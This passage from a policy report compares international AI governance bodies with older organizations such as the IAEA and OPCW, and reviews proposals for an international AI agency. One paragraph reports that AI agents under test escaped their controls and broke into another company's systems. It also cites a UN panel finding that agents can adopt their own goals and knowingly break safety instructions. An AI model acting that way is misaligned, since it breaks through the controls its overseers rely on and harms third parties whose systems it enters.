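| UN scientific panel | Guterres and his advisers | General Assembly resolution | September 2024 | Early 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Guterres and his advisers | General Assembly resolution | September 2024 | July 2026 |
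| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Founding treaty | July 2025 | Treaty not in force in August 2026 |

### The Global Partnership on AI

In 2018 Canada proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, and France co-sponsored it. At the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019, every member except the United States supported the plan. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) explains that the United States joined in 2020 partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China.

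The Trump administration did not want any association with the IPCC or climate change, so the panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The United States also wanted the OECD to host it and suggested basing it on the OECD's 2019 AI principles. Fifteen members founded the partnership.

GPAI's founders also gave up part of its purpose. Experts who joined expected to recommend policies, but the United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should only produce practical tools for carrying it out. The experts became frustrated and produced little that governments could use.

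GPAI had trouble with money and control too. Canada and France ran the expert groups from centres in Montreal and Paris, which left other members feeling that the partnership was not theirs. To attract members, the founders had let them expect small or voluntary contributions. Governments also found it almost impossible to pay into another government's centre. Without a steady budget, GPAI kept losing staff.

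In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI, which had grown to 29 members, would merge with the OECD's own work on AI. The combined group has 44 members and kept the GPAI name, but the attempt to build an IPCC for AI had become part of an existing organization.

Brookings concludes that governments should use existing bodies instead of building new ones, and that any new body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI's history supports the second conclusion better than the first. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat from the beginning, but the partnership still struggled because its members disagreed about its purpose.

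### The summits and what came out of them

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted later summits. The series has no statute or permanent staff, so each host sets the agenda, and the hosts soon dropped the word "safety" from the title. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration.

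Two products of the summits have lasted longer than the declarations. One is the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned from experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out six months later, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About thirty governments nominated advisers, but the writers had the final say over the text. Unlike at the IPCC, governments did not approve the summary line by line. This saved time, but means that no government has formally accepted the findings.

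The other is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States set up the first two institutes in 2023, and the network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. China is not a member. The institutes have tested models together to compare their methods, but they are not required to use the same ones.

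In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Earlier that year the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one the AI Security Institute. The American government dislikes talk of AI safety, so the network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay in.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

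In September 2024 an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments on AI. UN members accepted both ideas that month in a non-binding agreement on digital policy. They then needed eleven months to settle the details, and the General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025.

The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve as individuals, whereas the IPCC's members are governments. The panel writes a yearly report and shorter briefs on new issues. To get agreement, governments excluded military uses of AI and told the panel not to prescribe policies. The United States still voted against the list of members in February 2026.

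The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel published a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced several voluntary projects at the meeting, such as a fund for AI and a pledge on child safety. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

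Hickok and colleagues consider the two bodies a sign of growing agreement among governments. They work for an advocacy group that proposed such a panel to the UN's advisers in 2023, so they have some stake in its success. The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) is much more skeptical, writing that the UN's work on AI cannot lead to binding law and that nobody there was discussing a treaty. He was right about the two bodies' powers, though a government did raise the idea of a treaty a month later.

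### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is the only sponsor so far to found an AI organization by treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its statute in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO took about a year to go from proposal to signing, compared with almost three years for the IAEA, probably because a single government led the work and asked little of the others.

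China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), calls the 29 signatories founding members, although a signature alone does not normally make a state a member. Seven more governments signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists 37 countries in all, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The list does not include the United States, India, Japan or any member of the EU.

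Under the statute, as Magliveras describes it, a Council of all members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to hold a session. The Council tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members, twenty would be enough to hold a session, and if all twenty voted, fourteen could carry a decision.

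The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, compared with eighteen for the IAEA. If WAICO opened with only three members, two could hold a session, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone. Magliveras warns that WAICO's future would then be in doubt unless others joined soon. The treaty had not yet taken effect when he wrote in late August 2026.

Members will pay on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves. This money could help it avoid GPAI's funding problems, but it could also give Chinese technology firms some influence over it.

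The statute covers only civilian AI. WAICO is to help members train people and find suppliers of AI technology, and to "align and coordinate" their strategies, rules and technical standards. The functions Magliveras lists do not include checking what members do.

Eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at a Chinese university, described a far more powerful organization in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). It would monitor compliance with binding safety standards and pay for technology transfer from a fund supported by its richer members. Comparing his design with the signed text gives a fair idea of what WAICO's founders left out, but it is not evidence that China ever proposed those powers.

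WAICO might still influence standards. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology and asks whether they will adopt standards led by China. A country that depends on Chinese models and data centres might follow Chinese standards to keep its access, much as countries outside the Basel Committee adopted its rules.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization that is separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires countries that join to make sure that AI systems respect human rights and democracy. To get agreement, the negotiators left out national defence and let each state choose how to apply the duties to private companies. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Canada, Japan and Israel have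 also signed it.

### The Security Council takes up AI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls and broke into another company's systems. The UN panel published its first brief on 21 September and used the incident as its main example. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the panel found that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI agents, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions. The panel reported on a new danger within a few months, while governments were still paying attention, whereas the IPCC took almost two years to produce its first assessment.

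AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly that week, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 23 September France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, called ministers together to discuss the most advanced AI models. This was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that the Council should deal with the subject because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

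Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But five days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside bilateral talks, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

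China's support for the UN is hard to test because, as long as the United States opposes global rules, China can call for them without accepting inspections of its own companies. Founding WAICO outside the UN also gives China another forum, where the United States has no vote. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

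On the day Kratsios spoke, Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington. American and Chinese officials had just held their first talks on AI as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By the end of the visit, Trump and Xi had agreed to continue the talks and open a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

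The U.S.-China AI channel would serve much the same purpose as the 1986 convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, but unlike the channel, the convention describes the kind of accident a government has to report. Neither country has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel has no treaty behind it, so either president could close it at any time.

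Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The report also says that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

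Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes Xi's appeal for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and keep AI under human control, but no joint commitment on military decisions. Until the two governments publish a text, it is safer to treat Bessent's statement as an American account of the conversation than as a confirmed agreement.

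It is also unclear how far the promised November talks got. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or a working incident channel.

The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. At the summit, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

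### Three proposals without a text

Other governments proposed broader arrangements that autumn. On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly to "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan also saw a possible need for an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets common standards for telephone and data networks. He thought it was too late to halt AI development because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake. Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework.

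Singapore's idea is more specific than the declaration it signed that week with Finland, Norway and others, because the idea specifies a type of treaty. But Balakrishnan did not offer a draft or a date for talks, and exploring the idea does not commit any country to negotiate. AI also has no equivalent of the committee that the General Assembly set up to write the climate convention.

In November, Guterres called for a "globally inclusive" framework, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His successor will have to decide whether to keep his one-year deadline.

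On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which governments would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said the compact would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

The G20 has two advantages for this purpose. The United States and China are both members, and its leaders can act by communiqué, as they did when they created the Financial Stability Board in 2009. But the G20 normally needs consensus, so the United States could weaken the text or block it. Burnham's plan at least has a host, a date and a government willing to work on it, all of which Guterres's framework still needs.

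### Which powers these bodies have

| Body or agreement | Assessing evidence | Setting standards | Verifying compliance | Imposing consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI, within the OECD | Yes | Non-binding, through the OECD | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | No | No |
| Network of institutes | Yes, by testing models | Voluntary test methods | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | No | No |
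| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No |
| WAICO, once it opens | Not a listed function | Coordination among members | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Reports by the members themselves | No |
| US-China incident channel | No | No | No | No |

The EU can do more because its AI Act lets it demand information from companies and fine them. But it applies its own law to its own market and cannot send inspectors to a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

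Several national governments also have stronger powers than any of these bodies, though not all have given those powers to their AI institutes.

The Security Council could go further than any body in the table by ordering inspections, but its September meeting did not bring it closer to doing so.

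## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The AI bodies are too new to show what becomes of an organization over time, so the table compares twelve older organizations, including three that never opened.

| Body | Sponsor | Shock | Legal route | Time to operation | First powers | Years until it could verify or audit | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | United States, Britain, Canada | World War II | Treaty, plus an interim agreement | 3 years (1½ for PICAO) | Technical standards | 49 (52 for compulsory audits) | Routes and fares |
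| IAEA | United States | None | Treaty | 3 years 10 months | Nuclear aid, inspection of states that accept it | 5 | Inspection as a duty of membership |
| OPCW | United States, Soviet Union | None before the first draft | Treaty | 13 years | Inspection of all members | 0 | Immediate access to suspect sites |
| IEA | United States | Oil embargo | OECD decision, plus a treaty applied provisionally | 11 months | Binding oil stocks and sharing | Relies on members' reports | A detailed long-term programme |
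| UNSCOM | United States and other Security Council members | Gulf War | Security Council resolution | 67 days | Inspection and disarmament of Iraq | 0 | Every other country |
| Basel Committee | Group of Ten governors | Herstatt failure | Central bankers' decision | Under 8 months | Non-binding guidance | 37 | Legal force |
| FATF | G7 | None | Summit communiqué | Under 9 months | Recommendations | 11 at most | Legal force |
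| IPCC | UNEP, WMO, United States | None | Decisions of UNEP and the WMO | 17 months | Assessment of research | Never | Making rules |
| Test-ban organization | No single sponsor | None | Treaty, not in force | 3 years for the commission | Remote monitoring | 9 at most for monitoring, no inspections yet | Inspections until 44 states ratify |
| Atomic Development Authority | United States | Hiroshima | Treaty | Never opened | Planned: ownership, inspection, punishment | Never | Very little |
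| International Trade Organization | United States | World War II | Treaty | Never opened | Planned: rules on trade, jobs, cartels | Never | Little, but with many exceptions |
| Biological weapons inspectorate | Britain the most active | None | Protocol to a treaty | Never opened | Planned: visits and investigations | Never | Most ordinary laboratories |

The time to operation runs from the first draft or official request for a body to the start of its work, though the choice of starting point is partly a matter of judgement. The OPCW took 13 years from the American draft of 1984, but 29 from when the Geneva conference took up chemical weapons. The IPCC took 17 months from the WMO's request, but about three years from when UNEP's staff began seeking a climate body. For the Basel Committee, the count starts with Herstatt's failure, and for the FATF, it runs from the Paris summit to the first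 recommendations.

We measure how many years passed before each body could verify or audit, counting from its opening to when outsiders could first check a member's conduct on the body's behalf. We do not include reports that governments write about themselves.

The legal route explains how quickly the organizations started better than anything else in the table. The three that had to wait for ratifications took three years or more, while the five that did not all started within a year and a half. How soon an organization gained the power to verify depended mostly on its founding text. UNSCOM and the OPCW could inspect from the start because their founders had written inspection into their mandates. ICAO and the Basel Committee began without that power and took 49 and 37 years to get it.

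Eight of the twelve bodies opened and three did not. The twelfth, the test-ban organization, fits neither group because its commission is operating but its treaty is not in force, so the counts below cover the other eleven.

### Why powerful states sponsor organizations

Alone or with others, the United States sponsored all eight organizations that opened. It also sponsored the atomic authority and the International Trade Organization (ITO), neither of which opened, so its support was not enough. It is harder to tell whether that support was necessary, because the cases come from decades when the United States led most such efforts. China's World AI Cooperation Organization will be a useful test if it opens.

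Political scientists disagree about why a powerful state would want an organization and why weaker states would join one. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, starts with the aftermath of a major war, when the winner is suddenly much stronger than the other states. It can dominate them, abandon them, or try to turn its lead into a lasting order. The weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. The winner therefore accepts rules that limit how it uses its power, and in exchange the others commit to arrangements that favour the winner in the long run. Ikenberry expects this bargain when the gap in power is large and when the states are democracies, whose commitments are harder to undo.

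The IEA fits the logic of this bargain, although it followed an oil shock rather than a great war. The United States promised to share its own oil in an emergency, and its partners accepted a system that gives the largest oil users the most votes. The ITO does not fit. The United States had an enormous lead in the late 1940s, and its partners, many of them democracies, had already signed the charter, but the Truman administration could not get Congress to accept the limits. Ikenberry is explaining the postwar order as a whole, so the loss of one organization does not refute his theory, but it does make the theory a poor guide to which organizations will open.

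The Baruch Plan's failure fits Ikenberry's argument more easily. The Soviet Union was not a democracy, and the United States would have given up its bombs last, so the American promise of restraint was hard to believe.

*Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (Gruber 1999) questions whether states join organizations only when they expect to gain. Some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning they can set up an arrangement that benefits them whether or not others take part. Suppose a country's banks earn 10 while every government has its own rules. Its rivals then agree on a common standard and penalize banks that do not meet it. The country's banks now earn 6 if it stays out and 8 if it joins. Its government joins voluntarily, but the country is worse off than before because its banks can no longer earn 10. *Ruling the World*, also by Gruber, applies this argument to European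 monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

The case that best fits Gruber's argument is the Basel Committee's later capital accord, which Japan accepted after Britain and the United States had announced a joint standard. The argument allows that Japan expected to end up worse off than before, but the events do not prove it. France and the IEA fit the argument poorly, since France stayed outside for years and could still take part in the 1991 emergency plan. A group that goes ahead without other countries puts pressure on them only if it can keep them from something they need.

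Smaller states can apply the same pressure, as the members of the chemical weapons treaty did to the US Senate in 1997. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions, but disagrees with his explanation of why institutions have grown stronger and more numerous.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, pay more attention to the problem that governments are trying to solve. They assume that states choose an organization's features to suit that problem: who may join, which issues it covers, how much its central staff do, who controls decisions and how easily the rules can change. They then make predictions such as these:

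- If governments cannot see whether others are keeping a promise, they will give a central body more to do.
- If some members contribute much more than others, they will get more control.
- If the gains from a deal fall unevenly, governments will bring in more issues, so that the losers can get something in return.

The OPCW fits the prediction about central bodies. Governments could not tell who was hiding chemical weapons, so they created an inspectorate. Biological weapons are even easier to hide, which by the same logic should have led to a stronger inspectorate, but governments created none. Koremenos and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They expect central information to help only if it reduces the uncertainty, and the American negotiator Donald Mahley argued that no inspections could do so for biological weapons. But then we can't predict whether governments will choose inspection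 without knowing whether it would work, and governments disagreed about that in 2001.

ICAO also seems to contradict the prediction about uneven gains, since the delegates at Chicago dropped the question of routes instead of adding other issues to balance it. But *Institutions for Flying* (2003) finds that aviation fits the theory if we look beyond ICAO. The agreements between pairs of countries and the fares set by the airlines' association together acted as a cartel for more than thirty years.

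Other work suggests that the theory leaves out too much. Richards (1999), in *Toward a Positive Theory of International Institutions*, argues that scholars have neglected domestic politics, and Congress's failure to approve the ITO supports him. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, calls explanations based on the type of problem "weak and incomplete" for informal bodies, and the FATF's design supports this. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to centralize more when the temptation to cheat is strong. Money laundering creates such a temptation, because a country can attract money by being lax about where it comes from, yet the G7 set up the FATF as a task force with no legal power.

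None of these theories deals much with failure. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many attempts to design institutions fail because states misjudge their circumstances, wrongly predict how others will react or simply make mistakes.

### How often each feature appears

| Feature | Among the 8 bodies that opened | Among the 3 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The United States as a sponsor | 8 | 2 |
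| A recent shock | 4 | 2 |
| A mandate in a single field | 8 | 2 |
| Few demands on members at the start | 5 | 0 |
| A host or parent organization | 4 | 0 |
| An interim body | 3 | 1 |

Shocks were about as common among the failures as among the successes. The four organizations founded after a shock were ICAO, the IEA, UNSCOM and the Basel Committee. The OPCW would be a fifth if we counted the war with Iraq, which came late in its negotiation. A shock seems to have helped most when governments also had a quick legal route. After Hiroshima, governments agreed within months to create a commission to discuss atomic energy, but creating the authority itself required a treaty with the Soviet Union.

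A mandate can be narrow because it covers only one field or because it asks little of members. All eight successes dealt with only one field, but the atomic authority and the biological weapons inspectorate would have too. ICAO, the IAEA, the Basel Committee, the FATF and the IPCC asked little of their members at first, which none of the three failures would have done. But the IEA, UNSCOM and the OPCW had demanding powers from the start, so a modest beginning is not required for success.

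The modest bodies' perfect record also partly reflects selection, because modest bodies that fail are easily forgotten. One example is the advisory group on greenhouse gases that preceded the IPCC.

Four of the organizations had a host or parent (the IEA, UNSCOM, the Basel Committee and the IPCC), and all four started quickly. This may be due as much to their tasks as to their hosts. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal argue that governments usually rely on an existing institution, or change it slightly, even when it is not ideal, and build a new one only in particular circumstances. If so, the tasks left for new organizations are often those that no existing one could take on, and some of them would have been difficult under any arrangement.

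This list offers no way to judge interim bodies, because all five organizations whose signed treaties had to await ratification had one: ICAO, the IAEA, the OPCW, the ITO and the test-ban organization.

The clearest difference is that in all three failures a great power refused to take part, and the others then gave up. But several successful organizations also started without an important country, as ICAO did without the Soviet Union and the OPCW without Russia. A refusal matters when the organization can't do its job without that country, but it is easy to decide after the fact that this was so. The atomic authority clearly needed the Soviet Union, but it is less clear that the biological weapons inspectorate needed the United States. The other governments could have adopted the protocol on their own, as they had been prepared to do with the chemical treaty, but they chose not to.

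### What eleven cases can show

These counts can prove little. Five of the eleven bodies asked little of their members, and all five opened. There are 462 ways to pick five of the eleven bodies, and in 56 of them all five are bodies that opened. So even if asking little of members made no difference, this pattern would appear by chance about one time in eight. The same calculation for hosts gives about one in five.

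Even these odds are too generous, because they apply to a single idea tested on independent cases. The table has six features, and the more features we try, the more likely one is to line up with success by chance. The cases are not independent either, because the same country sponsored most of them and later founders borrowed from earlier ones.

Small samples are better for disproving rules than for establishing them. The IAEA shows that an organization can be founded without a crisis, the OPCW shows that inspections can begin without decades of trust, and the ITO shows that American sponsorship does not guarantee success.

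### What happens after an organization opens

All but one of the eight organizations that opened still exist, the exception being UNSCOM. This is better than the usual record. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ended by 2015. Those that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and 22 percent of them ended within ten years of their founding.

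The study's count of dead organizations includes 61 that successors replaced and 40 that merged with or were absorbed by other bodies. About one in five of the 561 organizations died because governments dissolved them, abandoned them or let them expire.

Technical and scientific organizations were less likely to end than economic ones, and when they did end, another body often took over their work. Security organizations were more likely to end without a successor. During the First World War and the ten years after it, 2 of 19 technical organizations ended, as did both of the security organizations that existed in 1914. Organizations with more members also lasted longer, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that this may be because successful organizations attract more members.

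The study leaves out organizations created by other organizations, such as the IPCC. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that an earlier study, covering 1981 to 1992, found that such organizations ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate. A host organization can therefore make a new body easier to found without ensuring that it lasts.

An organization that survives on paper may also be doing very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied seventy economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. She counted one as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded as much with one another as their size, distance and other basic features would predict. She called it a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than that. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. These appear to be shares of yearly observations, since an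 organization could move between groups. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, did not meet in full for eighteen years and then revived in 2012.

Gray found that organizations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real authority and worked in a city where people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives employees posted there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50 percent in Freetown, Sierra Leone. The same pattern would appear if governments put organizations they do not care about in unattractive cities, as they might. Gray controlled for how similarly the members vote at the UN, and pointed out that founders cannot always foresee a city's decline. The Caribbean Community put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly well off, and later had trouble filling senior posts as conditions worsened.

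Trade is an imprecise measure of an organization's success. By Gray's own account, the Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade but built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026) adds that a dormant organization can be useful because it keeps its legal authority and contacts in case governments need them again. The organization that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, lost its main purpose in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting and turned it into the OECD in 1961.

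Gray also distinguishes organizations whose members do not want them to act from organizations that lack the staff or skills to do what their members want. More money can help only with the second problem. The GPAI had both problems, since it was short of staff and its leading members did not want it to recommend policies.

An organization may need its sponsor less once it is running. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) finds that some withdrawals hasten an organization's death, but that the exit of a region's dominant power can instead lead to reform or unite the remaining members. The IPCC and the WHO have so far continued without the United States, though with less money.

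## In what order an AI agency could gain its powers

Most plans for an AI agency end with a body that can assess evidence, set standards and check compliance. The plans differ in which of these powers comes first and which governments have to agree before anything can start. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) collects forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, and later plans have added phases, dates and a full draft treaty.

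### Starting with a panel or a framework convention

The most cautious sequence begins with a scientific panel, adds a body that sets standards, and leaves verification until governments are ready for it. Ho and colleagues describe an expert commission and an organization that would write safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance later. They present these as options and don't propose an order for creating them. But they think agreement on the risks would help governments adopt common safety rules, and they expect monitoring to become necessary only "eventually".

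The IPCC is the usual precedent, but it is a poor one for a panel meant to become a regulator, since no panel did so in any of the five environmental fields. Maas and Villalobos cite Roberts's objection that AI is not ready even for a panel, because almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC. That objection is somewhat weaker now that two international bodies publish reports on AI. Maas and Villalobos also cite an objection from Bak-Coleman and colleagues that still holds, which is that climate scientists have rich data, while researchers who study digital technologies often depend on companies for access. Ho and colleagues also doubt that a standard-setter could keep up with AI progress.

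A framework convention followed by protocols would at least put governments under a treaty from the start. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised this idea at the UN. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan wants rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems can do, and a stake for every state, including those without advanced models. Cass-Beggs and colleagues have worked out a more detailed version, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarizes. Under their proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods existed.

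Governments can sign a framework convention without agreeing on numerical limits, which makes it easier to join but can delay binding limits for years. Governments agreed on the first ozone limits two years after the ozone convention, but the first binding targets under the climate convention took thirteen years to come into effect. Frontier AI looks more like the climate case, because the leading countries expect large gains from the technology they would have to limit.

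### Starting with national institutes

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from the government institutes that test AI models. The plan has five phases:

1. The institutes evaluate frontier models.
2. They build up their international network.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at AI summits.
4. An International AI Agency begins to monitor compliance with the safeguards.
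5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

A separate agreement would let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. Belfield accepts that this may take years or decades, but argues that each structure creates pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding.

The first two phases have largely happened. The third has stalled because it relied on summits that soon turned to other subjects. Many attendees of the 2025 Paris summit thought it was more like a trade show, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026). The Basel Committee is an encouraging precedent for a network that becomes a standard-setter, but some of the AI institutes lack the legal powers of bank supervisors. Scholefield and colleagues would solve this with a treaty that gives the network authority to pause the development of dangerous models. But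 the network would then lose its main advantage, which is that it can act without waiting for ratification.

The chip agreement would give countries that import chips a reason to accept audits, but like Altman's proposed forum, it would have little leverage over the United States and China.

### Starting with Washington and Beijing

Other plans start with those two countries. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario by a forecasting group, has them agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way. All AI research becomes public, so each side can see what the other is doing, and companies in several countries advance slowly until superintelligence arrives in 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post, describes the basic idea as an arms control deal, so that neither country has to worry that the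 other will cut corners and race ahead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Robinson, who wants immediate talks between the two governments and a first version of a UN-convened agency by 2028.

The worldwide chemical weapons treaty is a good precedent, since it followed a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union. Two countries can also inspect each other without founding an international organization. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. The agency trained American inspectors, sent them to Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors around American ones.

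Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a promise but cannot give it a reason to keep the promise as technology, leaders and relative power change. New START, a later treaty on nuclear arms, supports him. Although nothing had gone wrong with the monitoring, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, giving Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. But the treaty had been in force for eleven years by then, and an AI agreement that lasted as long would still be in force after the dates when most current forecasts say it would be needed.

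A harder question is whether the American and Chinese governments want a deal. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like. The two governments have begun to talk but have published nothing that suggests they agree on this.

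### Starting with inspectors

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose putting verification into the founding treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than sixteen leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

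They argue for doing this at once because partial steps would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore lead the coalition, form its first governing council, and press other countries to join.

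The OPCW shows that an organization can start inspections within weeks of opening if its treaty provides for it. But its two main sponsors had already agreed to destroy most of the weapons, whereas this treaty would require two rivals to stop developing something both still want. In that respect, the treaty is closer to the Baruch Plan. It would also restrict some AI research, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is much easier to hide than a hall full of chips, so this part of the treaty would face the objection that ended the biological weapons protocol.

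Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and they include a staged version that builds up to the full agreement. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and cites the IAEA as one example. It is a weak example, because the plan that came straight after Hiroshima was the one that failed. Chesterman's evidence about the present is stronger. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reports no political appetite for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI, even though Chesterman had argued for such an agency in 2021. The September 2026 call by twenty-two leaders suggests that the appetite has grown since, though not in Washington.

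### No single agency

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment expect several overlapping bodies to govern AI, an arrangement political scientists call a regime complex. They argue that governments need to make progress on science, standards, access and security at the same time, which one institution would struggle to do. They add that different tasks suit different members, so a small group can act where a universal body would stall, and that separate bodies can start without treaties.

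They also concede two drawbacks. Because nobody is in charge, the bodies may duplicate some work and leave other work undone. Financial regulation had this problem in the 1990s, so governments created the Financial Stability Forum. Dissatisfied countries can also go to whichever body suits them or create a rival, and China's new AI organization may turn out to be such a rival.

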